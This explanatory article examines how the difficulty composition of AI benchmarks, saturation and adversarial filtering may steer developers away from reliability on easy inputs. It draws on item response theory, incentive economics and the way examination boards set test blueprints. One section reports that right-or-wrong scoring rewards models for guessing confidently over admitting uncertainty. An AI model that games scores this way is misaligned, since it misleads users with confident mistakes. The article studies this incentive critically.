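# How the Difficulty of Benchmark Questions Shapes What AI Developers Optimize

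## Difficulty composition and the claim that it steers developers

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, which developers use to measure and compare their models. Benchmarks have grown steadily harder. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow et al., 2025) traces the progression in mathematics and science from primary-school word problems to graduate-level questions. When every leading model answers almost every question on a test correctly, the test can no longer rank them, so researchers replace it with one that the models fail. Some researchers now argue that this practice has the side effect of drawing developers' effort towards hard problems and away from getting easy ones right every time.

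A model can do well on research-level mathematics and still get elementary questions wrong. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest tier of a collection of research-level mathematics problems (The Next Web, 2026). *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published that November by a team mostly at Google DeepMind, presents a test of elementary questions. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from more than one company get it wrong. The paper does not name those models, but GPT-6 Astra answered incorrectly on about 3% of its attempts across the whole test. Kelly and colleagues call such failures "a byproduct of modern evaluation design".

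### Items, scores and saturation

An *item* is one question or task in a benchmark or examination. The usual *benchmark score* is a plain average. If a model answers item *i* correctly with probability *s*ᵢ, its score on *n* items is (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ)/*n*. Each item counts equally, so a range of difficulty gains weight only if it contains more items. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory on this observation, treating a benchmark as a distribution of difficulties and the score as a model's average performance over that distribution.

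The *difficulty composition* of a benchmark is the share of its items at each level of difficulty. A composition can be judged only by how well it matches a *target distribution*, the mix of difficulties that an evaluator wants the score to represent, such as the mix found in users' requests. A test of assistants for research mathematicians, for example, should consist mostly of hard items.

Two practices shift AI benchmarks towards harder questions, and the more familiar one is retiring benchmarks after *saturation*. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are near its ceiling and too close together to separate statistically. The paper uses leaderboard data to build a numerical index of saturation. If five models are bunched together at 30%, the paper calls that stagnation instead. Human-level performance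 doesn't amount to saturation either, since models can pass the human mark and still differ from one another. OpenAI used the word more loosely when it announced that Astra "saturates" FrontierMath Tier 4, because one model's high score doesn't show whether the test still separates that model from its rivals. Saturation can also be good news, since on a valid benchmark it may mean that models have solved the task.

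The other practice is *adversarial filtering*, in which test builders try candidate questions on chosen models and keep the ones the models get wrong. Builders can apply it to simple questions as well as expert ones. Kelly and colleagues kept a question that people find simple only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They warn that the resulting benchmark is not a uniform sample of everyday queries.

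### Three ways to measure difficulty

The oldest way to measure a question's difficulty is to have people rate it or try to answer it. Kelly and colleagues had four people attempt the first question in each family of variants, without calculators or web search, and kept only the families whose first question at least three of them solved. Individual answers to the remaining questions were still right only 90.8% of the time, and a reviewer attributed every wrong answer to a mistake by the person rather than a fault in the question.

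Difficulty can be measured more easily as the share of models that fail an item, but this share depends heavily on which models are tested. The same item appears hard when tested on small models and easy when tested on flagship models, and its apparent difficulty falls with each new generation.

*Item response theory* (IRT), which researchers in educational testing developed, tries to remove that dependence by placing test-takers' ability and items' difficulty on one scale. In its simplest form, with one parameter per item,

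P(correct) = logistic(ability − difficulty),

where logistic(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it. Two units above, the chance is about 88%, and two units below, about 12%. Researchers start from a table of which models answered which items, then estimate the abilities and difficulties that best account for it.

Sun and colleagues prefer IRT to the raw failure rate because they think difficulty should reflect how capable the failing models are, as well as how many of them fail. This advantage is limited. When every model answers every item equally often, the one-parameter IRT formula ranks items in the same order as the failure rate, though it also provides a scale on which differences in difficulty are meaningful. The rankings can differ when different models have answered different items. IRT can then use the models' estimated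 abilities to put all the items on one scale, which the failure rate cannot do.

Better statistics will not settle the disagreement between people and models about which questions are hard, because an IRT scale fitted to models' answers describes what is hard for models. Kelly and colleagues compared human and model accuracy on 19 kinds of elementary question and found a correlation of −0.64. Their human raters did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects in a picture was among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models. The team had selected all of the questions for making models fail, so the correlation may not hold for questions in general, but other examples of the disagreement are easy to find. In a single run of Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, 42 of the 53 models wrongly said "walk" when asked whether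 to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away.

"Easy" therefore has two senses. An item is *easy for people* if nearly all informed people answer it correctly, and *easy for models* if nearly all current models do. Retirement and adversarial filtering remove items that are easy for models. They don't remove items that are easy only for people, like the mug question, but someone has to think to write them. The worry about retired benchmarks concerns different questions, those that models already answer correctly about 95% of the time, and whether anyone still has a reason to work on the remaining 5%.

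### Consistency

A model is *consistent* if it gives the right answer every time it gets the same input or a trivial variant of it. An ordinary score does not capture this well, so researchers also use *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *pass^k*, the chance that all *k* succeed.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 97% of the time and its attempts are independent. The chance that all eight of eight attempts are correct is 0.97⁸, or about 78%. The chance that at least one is correct, which pass@8 measures, is 1 − 0.03⁸, less than one part in a trillion short of certainty. The model would look perfect on pass@8 but would fail about one time in five for a business that relied on eight correct answers in a row.

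The figure of 78% is the lowest pass^8 that a benchmark average of 97% allows. If a model always answers the same 97 of 100 items correctly and always misses the other three, its pass^8 is also 97%. Real models fall between these extremes. In Kelly and colleagues' test, GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single attempts and on all four attempts for 97.5% of questions. Independent errors would have lowered the four-attempt figure to about 91.5%, so its remaining errors are mostly on questions it misses repeatedly. GPT-6 Luna, a much smaller OpenAI model, fell from 74.8% to 60.9%, so a good part of its error comes from inconsistency. Trivial changes to the questions lower the scores further. When GPT-6.2 Astra attempted four versions of each question four times, it got all sixteen attempts right for 92.4% of questions.

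### How a score reaches training

Developers try to keep benchmark items out of training data because they learn little from testing a model that has seen the answers. A score therefore influences a model mainly through the choices people make after looking at it.

Developers make some of these choices during training. They save copies of a model, known as checkpoints, and use benchmark scores to decide which copy to keep and which training runs to continue. They also try several mixtures of training data and keep the one that scores best. Sun and colleagues point out that if a model is improving at a level of difficulty where the benchmark has no items, its score may barely move, and the developers may abandon a promising run. Their example is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school contest with 30 problems a year. Developers widely use these problems to monitor reinforcement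 learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on problems whose answers a computer can check. On the 2024 and 2025 sets, the five widest gaps in difficulty between neighbouring items together cover about half of the range.

Benchmarks also guide later decisions about deployment, as Akhtar and colleagues note, and developers use the scores in publicity. OpenAI's launch page for Astra led with its scores, and The Next Web compared the new FrontierMath score with the 83.0% of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. A gain of that size is possible only on a test where the earlier model left room for improvement. Developers also choose which scores to leave out. The reports for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 give no score on the older tests MMLU and MATH-500, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). Saturation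 can explain such an omission, but so can cost or positioning.

### The four steps of the claim

The claim that hard benchmarks make models worse at easy things is a chain of four steps.

- *Weight*: the mix of difficulties in a benchmark decides which improvements raise its score.
- *Response*: developers pursue those improvements.
- *Trade-off*: that work damages performance on easy inputs, or uses up effort that would otherwise have gone into them.
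- *Outcome*: the models that companies release fail easy inputs more often than they would have if the mix had been different.

Each step needs its own evidence. The weight step is close to arithmetic, but it could be true even if the response step is false, because developers also have private tests and customer complaints to guide them. Developers might focus on hard problems without any trade-off if training on those problems also improves performance on easy ones. And a trade-off found in a laboratory experiment might never reach the public if developers notice the damage and repair it before release.

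Vendrow and colleagues state the early steps most clearly. They describe a life cycle in which models start below 50% on a new benchmark and level off at around 90–95%, after which researchers blame the remaining errors on faulty answer keys and everyone moves on to something harder. They conclude that developers are "never encouraged to achieve proper reliability" on the old material, which is an argument about incentives. Both they and Kelly and colleagues also count failures in finished models. The outcome step claims that there are more of these failures than there would otherwise have been. The counts are only partial evidence for that claim because they don't show how many failures there would have been otherwise.

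### Rival explanations

Models may fail easy inputs for reasons that would exist whatever the benchmarks contained. One possible reason is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A model that has seen a famous riddle thousands of times may give the textbook answer even after someone has changed the crucial detail. Kelly and colleagues attribute 8% of the wrong answers in their test to habits of this kind and 73% to misreading an image. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trains a language model from scratch to imitate solutions of a sliding-tile puzzle, to show how imitation itself can produce uneven ability.

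The wording of a question, or more broadly its surface form, also matters. In one family of four near-identical spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same version and little trouble with the other three. Model size and the amount of computation a model uses before answering matter as well. Companies sell small models because they are cheap to run, but small models make more mistakes. Most of the errors in carrying out simple text procedures came from the smallest models. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash got all sixteen attempts in a family right 8.0% of the time with its reasoning switched off, compared with 44.7% at high effort.

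These explanations concern where a failure comes from, while the claim is largely about why it lasts, so both could be true. For example, poor counting in pictures could begin in the pretraining data and persist because fixing it would not raise any score that developers watch by much. To separate the two causes, a researcher would have to hold the data and model size fixed and change only the mix of question difficulties that guides the model's development.

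Benchmarks can overstate how often models fail. Vendrow and colleagues checked fifteen older benchmarks by hand and found that, on most of them, faulty questions or answer keys accounted for more than half of the models' apparent errors. Adversarial filtering also inflates the error count, because the test's builders keep only questions that some model missed, and such misses may be rare in ordinary use.

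## Theory: how the mix of items decides which improvements raise a score

Because a score is an average over items, Sun and colleagues can calculate how far a benchmark's comparison of two models may differ from the comparison an evaluator wanted. Their theory covers how the mix of items weights different improvements, but not whether developers then pursue the improvements that raise the score most. Economists had modeled that question about incentives long before anyone ranked language models.

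### The score as an average over difficulties

Sun and colleagues place every item on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest) and write *s*(*z*) for a model's expected performance on items of difficulty *z*. A benchmark of *n* items puts a weight of 1/*n* at the difficulty of each one. Mathematicians call such an assignment of weights a measure, here written ν, and the score is the integral of performance against it:

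score = ∫ *s*(*z*) dν(*z*).

For a finite list of items, this is the familiar average in another notation. The notation lets an evaluator replace ν with a second measure, μ, that describes the target distribution. Let Δ(*z*) be one model's advantage over another at difficulty *z*. Its lead on the benchmark is the average of Δ weighted by ν, while the lead that matters to the evaluator is the average of Δ weighted by μ. Even though the models' abilities are the same in both calculations, the two leads can differ in size and even in sign.

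The possible discrepancy depends on how far apart ν and μ are. Sun and colleagues use the 1-Wasserstein distance, *W*, which treats the benchmark's weights as a heap of sand spread along the difficulty scale. The distance is the least work needed to reshape the heap into the target, counting work as the amount of sand times how far it travels. If half the weight has to move 0.2 along the scale and the rest can stay put, the distance is 0.1. Their first theorem is

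|lead on the benchmark − lead on the target| ≤ *L* × *W*(ν, μ),

where *L* is the steepest rate at which one model's advantage changes with difficulty. A model that is ahead by the same margin at every difficulty has an *L* of zero, and no mix of items can distort its lead. Suppose instead that the advantage changes steadily by 30 points from the easiest items to the hardest (*L* = 0.3) and that the benchmark lies 0.164 from the target. The distortion is then at most 4.9 points, so any larger lead on the benchmark has the same sign on the target. Running the test on more items, or more often, reduces random error but leaves this distortion alone if the mix stays the same.

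Evaluators often have no target distribution. Sun and colleagues prove that weighting all difficulties equally is then the safest choice. Suppose an evaluator knows one model's average advantage over the whole difficulty scale but not where on the scale it lies. Under any uneven weighting, the advantage could lie where the weights are low, and the measured lead would be too small. Only equal weighting rules this out. However, an evaluator who knows that most requests are easy has a better target than equal weighting.

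### Improvements that fall between items

Their other main theorem concerns the *largest gap*, the longest stretch of the difficulty scale that contains no item. Suppose a model improves by some fixed amount across a band of difficulties. If the band is no wider than the largest gap, then in the worst case no statistical test on the benchmark can detect the improvement more often than it raises a false alarm, however many times the developers rerun the items. If the band is wider than the gap, a test will detect the improvement given enough reruns.

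If a model improves only at difficulties where a benchmark has no items, its chance of answering each item correctly doesn't change, so its score doesn't either. The same reasoning applies to losses. If a new benchmark's easiest item has a difficulty of 0.3 on a scale it shares with older tests, a model could become less reliable on everything below 0.3 without its score changing.

This is a rather artificial worst case, because the improvement has to fall entirely inside the gap. If training also improves performance at neighbouring difficulties, some of the gain will show up in scores on the items on either side of the gap.

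### What the survey of 25 benchmarks can show

Sun and colleagues measured both quantities for 25 popular benchmarks in seven domains, including mathematics, coding and medicine. For 21 of them, they ran 12 models of 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters several times on every item and estimated difficulties with one-parameter IRT. For the other four, which test models as agents on multi-step tasks, they took results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public evaluation project. They had no particular use in mind for the benchmarks, so they measured how far each one was from an even spread.

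Ten of the 25 benchmarks lay at a distance of 0.10 or more. ScienceQA, a set of science questions, was the furthest at 0.178, and MATH-500 was at 0.164. Eight benchmarks had a largest gap of at least 0.10, led by AMC23, a set of 40 mathematics contest problems, at 0.217. Short tests are bound to have wider gaps, but HumanEval, with 164 programming problems, had one of 0.165. The thresholds are arbitrary and several benchmarks fall close to them, so uncertainty in the difficulty estimates could change either count slightly.

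The team also tested whether the mix of items affects model rankings. They removed items from each of eight mathematics benchmarks to make the spread more even, ranked the 12 models on the remaining items, and compared that ranking with the models' average results on the other seven benchmarks. The average rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, compared with 0.895 when the same number of items was removed at random. More than half of the gain came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, and three of the eight showed no gain.

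None of this shows whether benchmarks are short of easy items, because Sun and colleagues first rescale each benchmark so that its easiest item is at 0 and its hardest at 1. If a benchmark's items are spread evenly over the full range, deleting the easier half raises its distance from an even spread to 0.25 on the original scale. Rescaling returns the distance to roughly zero and hides the large gap at the easy end. This is why CORE-Bench Hard, a demanding test of whether agents can reproduce published research, has the smallest distance of all 25 benchmarks, at 0.036. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, also fall below 0.10.

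The distance has no direction either, so a benchmark crowded with easy items gets the same number as its mirror image crowded with hard ones, although the paper's plots of the distributions show the difference. The theory also leaves out how developers respond to scores.

### A worked example

A hypothetical benchmark has 500 items, of which 20% are easy for models, 20% medium and 60% hard. The inputs from a developer's users are 90% easy, 8% medium and 2% hard. The developer can raise accuracy either on easy items from 97% to 99.9% or on hard items from 30% to 40%.

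| | Easy: 97% to 99.9% | Hard: 30% to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in benchmark score | 0.58 points | 6 points |
| Gain in accuracy on users' inputs | 2.6 points | 0.2 points |

Each figure is the share of items multiplied by the change in accuracy. The work on easy items removes 29 of every 30 errors on those items but adds only 0.58 points to the score. A score near 50% on 500 items has a sampling error of about 2 points, so the improvement would be too small to distinguish from noise. A developer who scored the easy items separately would have a better chance of noticing it.

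In this example, the mix of items can also reverse the ranking of two models. If one model gets the easy improvement and an otherwise identical model gets the hard one, the second scores 5.4 points higher on the benchmark, but the first is 2.4 points more accurate on what users send.

The mix is only part of the reason, because a model that already gets 97% of easy items right can gain at most 3 points on them, whatever their share of the benchmark. If the benchmark were 60% easy and 20% hard, the easy improvement would add 1.7 points to the overall score and the hard one would add 2. The two improvements would raise the score equally only if there were about three and a half easy items for every hard one. Retiring a saturated benchmark therefore removes a reward that had already become small.

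The result also depends on counting every input equally. If users value a correct answer to a hard request more than 13 times as much as one to an easy request, the work on hard items serves them better. That may well be true of a research tool but is less plausible for a system that books appointments. The table also leaves out what each improvement costs to make and whether making one affects the other.

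### When rewarding one task draws effort from another

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents a model of costs. A principal is someone who relies on an agent to do work and rewards the agent according to measured results. The model was new in giving the agent several tasks, some of which the principal can measure better than others. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and written expression.

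The agent in the model divides effort between tasks and bears a cost that depends on the whole combination. On each task, the agent works until a little more effort would cost as much as it earns. Suppose that only task 1 earns a measured reward and that the agent does some of task 2 anyway, as a conscientious teacher would. It follows from the model's equations that each extra unit of effort on task 1 changes effort on task 2 by

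−*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂.

Here *C*₁₂ is the rate at which work on one task raises the marginal cost of work on the other, and *C*₂₂, which is always positive, is the rate at which the marginal cost of task 2 rises as the agent does more of it. The sign of *C*₁₂ determines how a reward for task 1 affects task 2. If it is positive, the tasks compete and the reward diverts effort from task 2. If it is zero, task 2 is unaffected. If it is negative, work on one task lowers the marginal cost of the other, and the reward increases work on both. Economists call competing tasks substitutes and mutually helpful ones complements, and *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) applies these terms to the design of AI systems.

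In the extreme case, effort is a single pool that the agent can spend on either task, and the unmeasured task is essential. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a home-remodelling contractor. The customer can measure the contractor's punctuality but not the contractor's care and attention to detail. Any bonus for punctuality draws all of the contractor's effort away from care, so the customer does best to pay a fixed price.

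The model fits AI developers imperfectly. No contract pays them per benchmark point, and they have a separate incentive to be reliable on easy inputs because customers notice failures and may leave. Both kinds of relationship between tasks are plausible, since work on easy and hard inputs can compete for the same researchers' time and computing budget, while a better pretrained model can make fewer mistakes on both. The theory doesn't establish which effect is larger, and the later evidence from schools and training experiments is useful largely because it bears on that question.

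Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, apply the 1991 model to benchmarks directly. A benchmark designer chooses a weight for each item, and a laboratory responds by choosing how much to spend on pretraining, on fine-tuning with example answers and on reinforcement learning. Each activity can raise performance on many items at once. With the items sorted into easy and hard groups, the laboratory's best response produces

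improvement on easy items = *M*ₑₑ*v*ₑ + *M*ₑₕ*v*ₕ,

where *v*ₑ and *v*ₕ are the weights on easy and hard items. *M*ₑₑ is how strongly a reward for easy items improves easy items, and *M*ₑₕ is how strongly a reward for hard items does so. If *M*ₑₕ is positive, work on hard items spills over to easy ones. If it is negative, that work does damage.

In an ordinary average the weights add up to one, so giving hard items more weight leaves less for easy ones. Shifting weight from easy to hard items changes the outcome on easy items in proportion to *M*ₑₕ − *M*ₑₑ. Easy performance can therefore rise but still end up lower than it would have been under a different mix, so steady improvement in released models on easy inputs cannot by itself refute the outcome step. The shift avoids lowering easy performance relative to the original mix only if rewarding hard items improves easy ones at least as much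 as rewarding easy items directly. This is a demanding condition, though it could hold if methods developed for hard problems are far more productive than patching simple errors.

To serve society best, Haupt and colleagues propose weighting items by their social value, then reducing the weight of those that are hard to improve or whose results vary a lot between training runs. In a group of small models that differed only in their random starting conditions, results on three adversarially built benchmarks, HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Challenge, varied noticeably more than results on the rest, so the rule would give these three less weight than a plain average does. When estimating how easily developers could improve each item, Haupt and colleagues left out items that models answered correctly more than 95% or less than 5% of the time. The study therefore provides little evidence about nearly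 solved items, which are the ones that raise the worry about easy inputs.

People often sum up such problems as *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Haupt and colleagues word it as "once a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law covers cheating and selective reporting as well as shifts of effort, and it doesn't specify when the damage occurs or how large it is. It also doesn't fit the worked example, where a developer who raises hard accuracy from 30% to 40% has made a real improvement and the score still measures it correctly. Any problem there would come from improvements the developer didn't make elsewhere.

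### Scoring that rewards guessing

The way a benchmark marks answers also creates an incentive. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students in an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who has a 10% chance of being right expects 0.1 points from guessing and none from writing "I don't know", so guessing gives a higher expected score whenever the student has some chance of being right. Of ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the other, WildBench, gave partial credit.

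They propose announcing a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a model with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) from answering, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. For example, a 3-point penalty makes answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence.

Hard items increase the gain from guessing because the model knows fewer of the answers. Suppose the model in the worked example knows the answers to 30% of the hard items and 97% of the easy ones, and guesses correctly one time in ten on the rest. Guessing then adds 4.2 points to its score through the hard items and 0.06 through the easy ones. Adding easy items would reduce the total gain but not eliminate it, because on any item marked only right or wrong, a guess still scores higher on average than a blank.

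A habit of guessing only partly explains failures on easy inputs. It does not by itself make a model miss questions it could otherwise get right, because a model that knows an answer does not need to guess. The habit does harm when the model is unsure, which can happen even on questions that look simple, such as the birthday of a little-known person. The user then gets a confident mistake instead of being told that the model doesn't know.

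In a follow-up study, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four leading models answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and decline to answer if the two responses disagreed. This reduced errors in all four but also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and from 37% to 34% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy scoring would have rejected the procedure, but it improved all four models' scores when the scoring deducted a point for each error.

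Developers do not always look only at accuracy. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini, although on the same set of questions the newer model was slightly less accurate, declined to answer more often, and made far fewer errors.

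## How examination boards choose the difficulty of their questions

Examination boards chose mixes of difficulty long before AI developers did, and they usually decide on the mix before anyone writes a question. They record it in a *test blueprint*, which sets how many questions a test will have on each topic and at each level of difficulty. The main professional code for this work is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association (AERA) published with two other bodies in 2014.

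### From purpose to blueprint

Under the *Standards*, test developers begin by stating who will take the test and what the scores are for. This includes deciding whether scores will mainly compare people with one another or show whether each person has reached a fixed level, so two tests of the same subject can need quite different questions.

For a licensing examination, the board next finds out what the job involves. *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025) describes the usual method, called a practice analysis. Experts list the tasks of the profession, and a representative sample of practitioners rates how often each task comes up or how important it is. A task can be rare but important. Severe allergic reactions, for example, are rare in most clinics, but a doctor who mishandles one may kill the patient. Margolis and colleagues advise boards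 to ask directly about whichever quality will determine the test's content, and to repeat the analysis about every seven to ten years. The analysis gives the board a target distribution for content, based on evidence about the work.

The board then turns its priorities into shares. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is a US government survey of what schoolchildren know. Its blueprints are called frameworks, and the newest for mathematics is the National Assessment Governing Board's *2026 NAEP Mathematics Framework*. For the 2024 test, NCES's *Distribution of Mathematics Questions* (NCES is the National Center for Education Statistics) gives these percentages:

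| Content area | Grade 4 target | Grade 4 actual | Grade 8 target | Grade 8 actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number properties and operations | 40 | 40 | 20 | 23 |
| Measurement | 20 | 17 | 15 | 16 |
| Geometry | 15 | 15 | 20 | 17 |
| Data analysis, statistics and probability | 10 | 12 | 15 | 16 |
| Algebra | 15 | 16 | 30 | 28 |

The actual shares are all within three points of their targets. A board can also set minimum shares within these areas. Draft specifications that the National Assessment Governing Board (2020) discussed required at least a third of the grade 4 number items to deal with fractions.

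The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) sets a range instead of a single target for each category's share of the questions. In the first of the exam's three parts, the *Step 1 Content Outline and Specifications* allots 60–70% of items to applying foundational science, 20–25% to diagnosis, 6–9% to communication and 4–6% to practice-based learning. A separate list by discipline allots 45–55% to pathology, 30–40% to physiology and 5–10% to genetics. The minimums on the full list add up to 135%, so some items must count towards more than one discipline.

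Boards often specify how demanding the questions should be as well as each topic's share of the test, which produces a grid. NAEP's mathematics framework has three levels of complexity, according to NCES. Smarter Balanced, which supplies tests to US schools, uses levels of "depth of knowledge" in its *Mathematics Interim Assessment Blocks Fixed Form Blueprint* (2025). In the 15-item grade 3 block on measurement and data, four items cover time, volume and mass at levels 1 or 2, and two cover representing and interpreting data at levels 2 or 3.

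Such levels describe the thinking a question requires, not how many people get it wrong. Many children will make mistakes in a long multiplication, though it requires only a routine procedure. Boards therefore also set statistical targets. *Test Design and Development* (Doğan, 2016), a presentation by an NCES researcher, lists the options: an even spread of difficulties, a cluster at, below or above the students' level, or extra items at selected points. Doğan also suggests keeping only items that between 5% and 95% of test-takers answer correctly, which would exclude an item that 99% get right, however important its content.

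### From draft questions to a comparable score

Writers produce more items than the test needs, and reviewers check them for accuracy, clarity and fairness. The board then pretests the items that pass review, often by including them unscored in a live examination. It doesn't know how difficult the items are until it has pretested them. To assemble a test, it picks a set of items that meets both the content shares and the statistical targets.

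Next year's test will contain different items, so the board needs a way to make the scores comparable. A common method is to include some of the same items in both tests. In Doğan's small example, form A contains items 1, 2 and 3, and form B contains items 3, 4 and 5. Item 3 is the *anchor*. If a separate IRT analysis of each form puts item 3 at a difficulty of 0.4 on form A's scale and −0.1 on form B's, the board can add 0.5 to every difficulty and ability on form B to put both forms on the same scale. It can do this because the zero point of an IRT scale is arbitrary. Real tests use many anchors because the estimate for any one item contains error.

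Equating lets a licensing board keep the same standard from year to year even if the questions vary in difficulty. AERA and its partners criticize boards that move the pass mark to control how many people enter a profession, because a pass should mean that the candidate has met the standard. A licensing test can therefore work well even if every candidate passes, whereas a ranking test has to separate candidates. AI researchers treat saturated benchmarks differently from how boards treat licensing tests that everyone passes. One common reason licensing boards revise their questions is that the work has changed. For example, new guidelines on hormone replacement therapy in the early 2000s led to a review of the related USMLE questions.

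### How much an item reveals

The statistical case for leaving out easy items comes from a quantity called *item information*. It measures how much one answer narrows down a test-taker's ability. Take the IRT formula from earlier and add a parameter *a*, called discrimination, for how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

*P* = logistic(*a*(*θ* − *b*)),

where *θ* is ability and *b* is difficulty. Let *x* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The log-likelihood of the answer is

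ℓ = *x* ln *P* + (1 − *x*) ln(1 − *P*).

The slope of *P* with respect to ability is *aP*(1 − *P*), so the slope of ℓ simplifies to *a*(*x* − *P*). Statisticians define information as the variance of that slope. Since *x* is a single right-or-wrong outcome with variance *P*(1 − *P*),

information = *a*²*P*(1 − *P*).

With *a* = 1, an item that a test-taker has a 50% chance of answering correctly gives 0.25 units of information. An item with a 99% chance gives 0.0099, so it takes about 25 of these to give as much information as one item with a 50% chance. The board learns little from such an easy item because it is already nearly certain that the test-taker will answer correctly.

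The standard error of an ability estimate is about one divided by the square root of the total information from all the items. A hundred items that a candidate has a 50% chance of answering correctly give a standard error of 0.2 on the ability scale, while a hundred items at 99% give about 1, which is too large to separate most candidates. A board that wants to rank candidates after only a few hours of testing therefore has a good reason to drop the items that nearly everyone gets right.

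The formula is symmetrical, so an item that 1% of people can answer is as uninformative as one that 99% can answer. The most informative benchmark for today's models would use items that they get right about half the time, and would leave out impossible items as well as easy ones.

### How widely to spread the difficulties

Around 1950, several researchers in the United States found that, contrary to intuition, ranking a whole group often does not require items at many levels of difficulty. In *An Investigation of the Relation of the Reliability of Multiple Choice Tests*, Lord (1951) compared hypothetical tests with different average difficulties and different spreads of difficulty. For items of the usual quality, scores were most reliable when all the items were about equally difficult. Lord published a journal version in 1952.

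The best difficulty level was somewhat easier than midway between pure guessing and a perfect score. *Optimum Item Difficulty for a Multiple Choice Test* (Sorum, 1958) gives a formula that explains the midpoint. If a share *p* of people know the answer and the rest guess among *k* options, the share who get it right is *p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*. With four options, if half the group knows the answer, 62.5% will answer correctly.

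The result depends on how noisy the items are. With *a* = 1, an item provides 42% as much information about a person two units above its difficulty as about someone exactly at that level, so items of middling difficulty are useful for measuring nearly everyone. With *a* = 3, the figure falls to 1%, and the board needs items spread along the scale. If items had no noise, fifty items of equal difficulty would only split the group in two. Lord (1952), in *A Theory of Test Scores*, therefore treats the relation between score and ability as a function of both item difficulty and the correlations between items.

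Lee Cronbach and Willard Warrington studied the same trade-off in 1952 for tests used to accept or reject people. A test whose items all had the same difficulty worked very well at one cutting score and much less well at others. Spreading the difficulties made the test useful over a wider range of cutting scores, but less accurate at the score where it worked best.

### Questions placed around a pass mark

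The passing score matters more to a licensing board than any other score. Margolis and colleagues emphasize precision around it, because errors there lead the board to license unqualified people or turn away qualified ones. AERA and its partners add that scores can be less precise for candidates who clearly pass or fail. Some computer-based tests stop early for such candidates.

To decide as precisely as possible who passes, a licensing board sets most questions at a difficulty near the pass mark, even if the typical candidate finds them easy. A board that wanted to rank the same candidates would use harder questions. Licensing examinations are therefore the closest human equivalent to a benchmark that tests whether models are good enough at ordinary work.

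The comparison has limits, since a candidate can usually pass without getting every item right. Some programs let a high score in one area make up for a low score in another, as a benchmark average does. Others require an acceptable result on each of several tests, so excellent answers on advanced material cannot make up for failing the test of basic skills. AERA and its partners also warn against legislating a pass mark such as 70% without knowing how hard the questions are. In a one-parameter model where all items are equally difficult, scoring 70% requires an ability 0.85 units above that difficulty. If the items become one unit easier, the required ability also falls by one unit.

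Boards can state all of these priorities in one curve, the *target information curve*, which shows how much information the test should provide at each level of ability. Doğan describes three shapes: roughly level, peaked at the cutting scores, or matched to the distribution of test-takers' abilities. The Dutch psychometrician Wim van der Linden helped develop methods that assemble a test to fit such a curve by computer. Each item *i* in the bank gets a variable *x*ᵢ, which is 1 if the test includes the item and 0 if it doesn't. The program looks for the selection that brings the total

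Σ *x*ᵢ*I*ᵢ(*θ*)

as close as possible to the target at several chosen abilities, where *I*ᵢ(*θ*) is the information from item *i*. It must also respect limits on length and the content shares in the blueprint.

A standard error of 0.3 at the pass mark requires an information target of 1/0.3², or about 11.1 units. If *a* = 1, a test could reach this with 45 items that candidates at the pass mark have a 50% chance of answering correctly, but it would need more than 1,100 items if the chance were 99%. A program that selects items only for their information will therefore leave the very easy ones in the bank unless the board adds a rule that requires them, as NAEP's drafters did for fractions.

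### Easier items for weaker test-takers

Boards add easy items when test takers need them. The National Assessment Governing Board's *NAEP Assessment of Mathematics in Puerto Rico* describes one case. In 2003, pupils in Puerto Rico's public schools took the NAEP mathematics test for the first time, and they skipped or wrongly answered so many items that NAEP did not report the results that year. Changes to the translation allowed NAEP to report some results in 2005, but in 2007 the analysts still could not produce a stable comparison over time.

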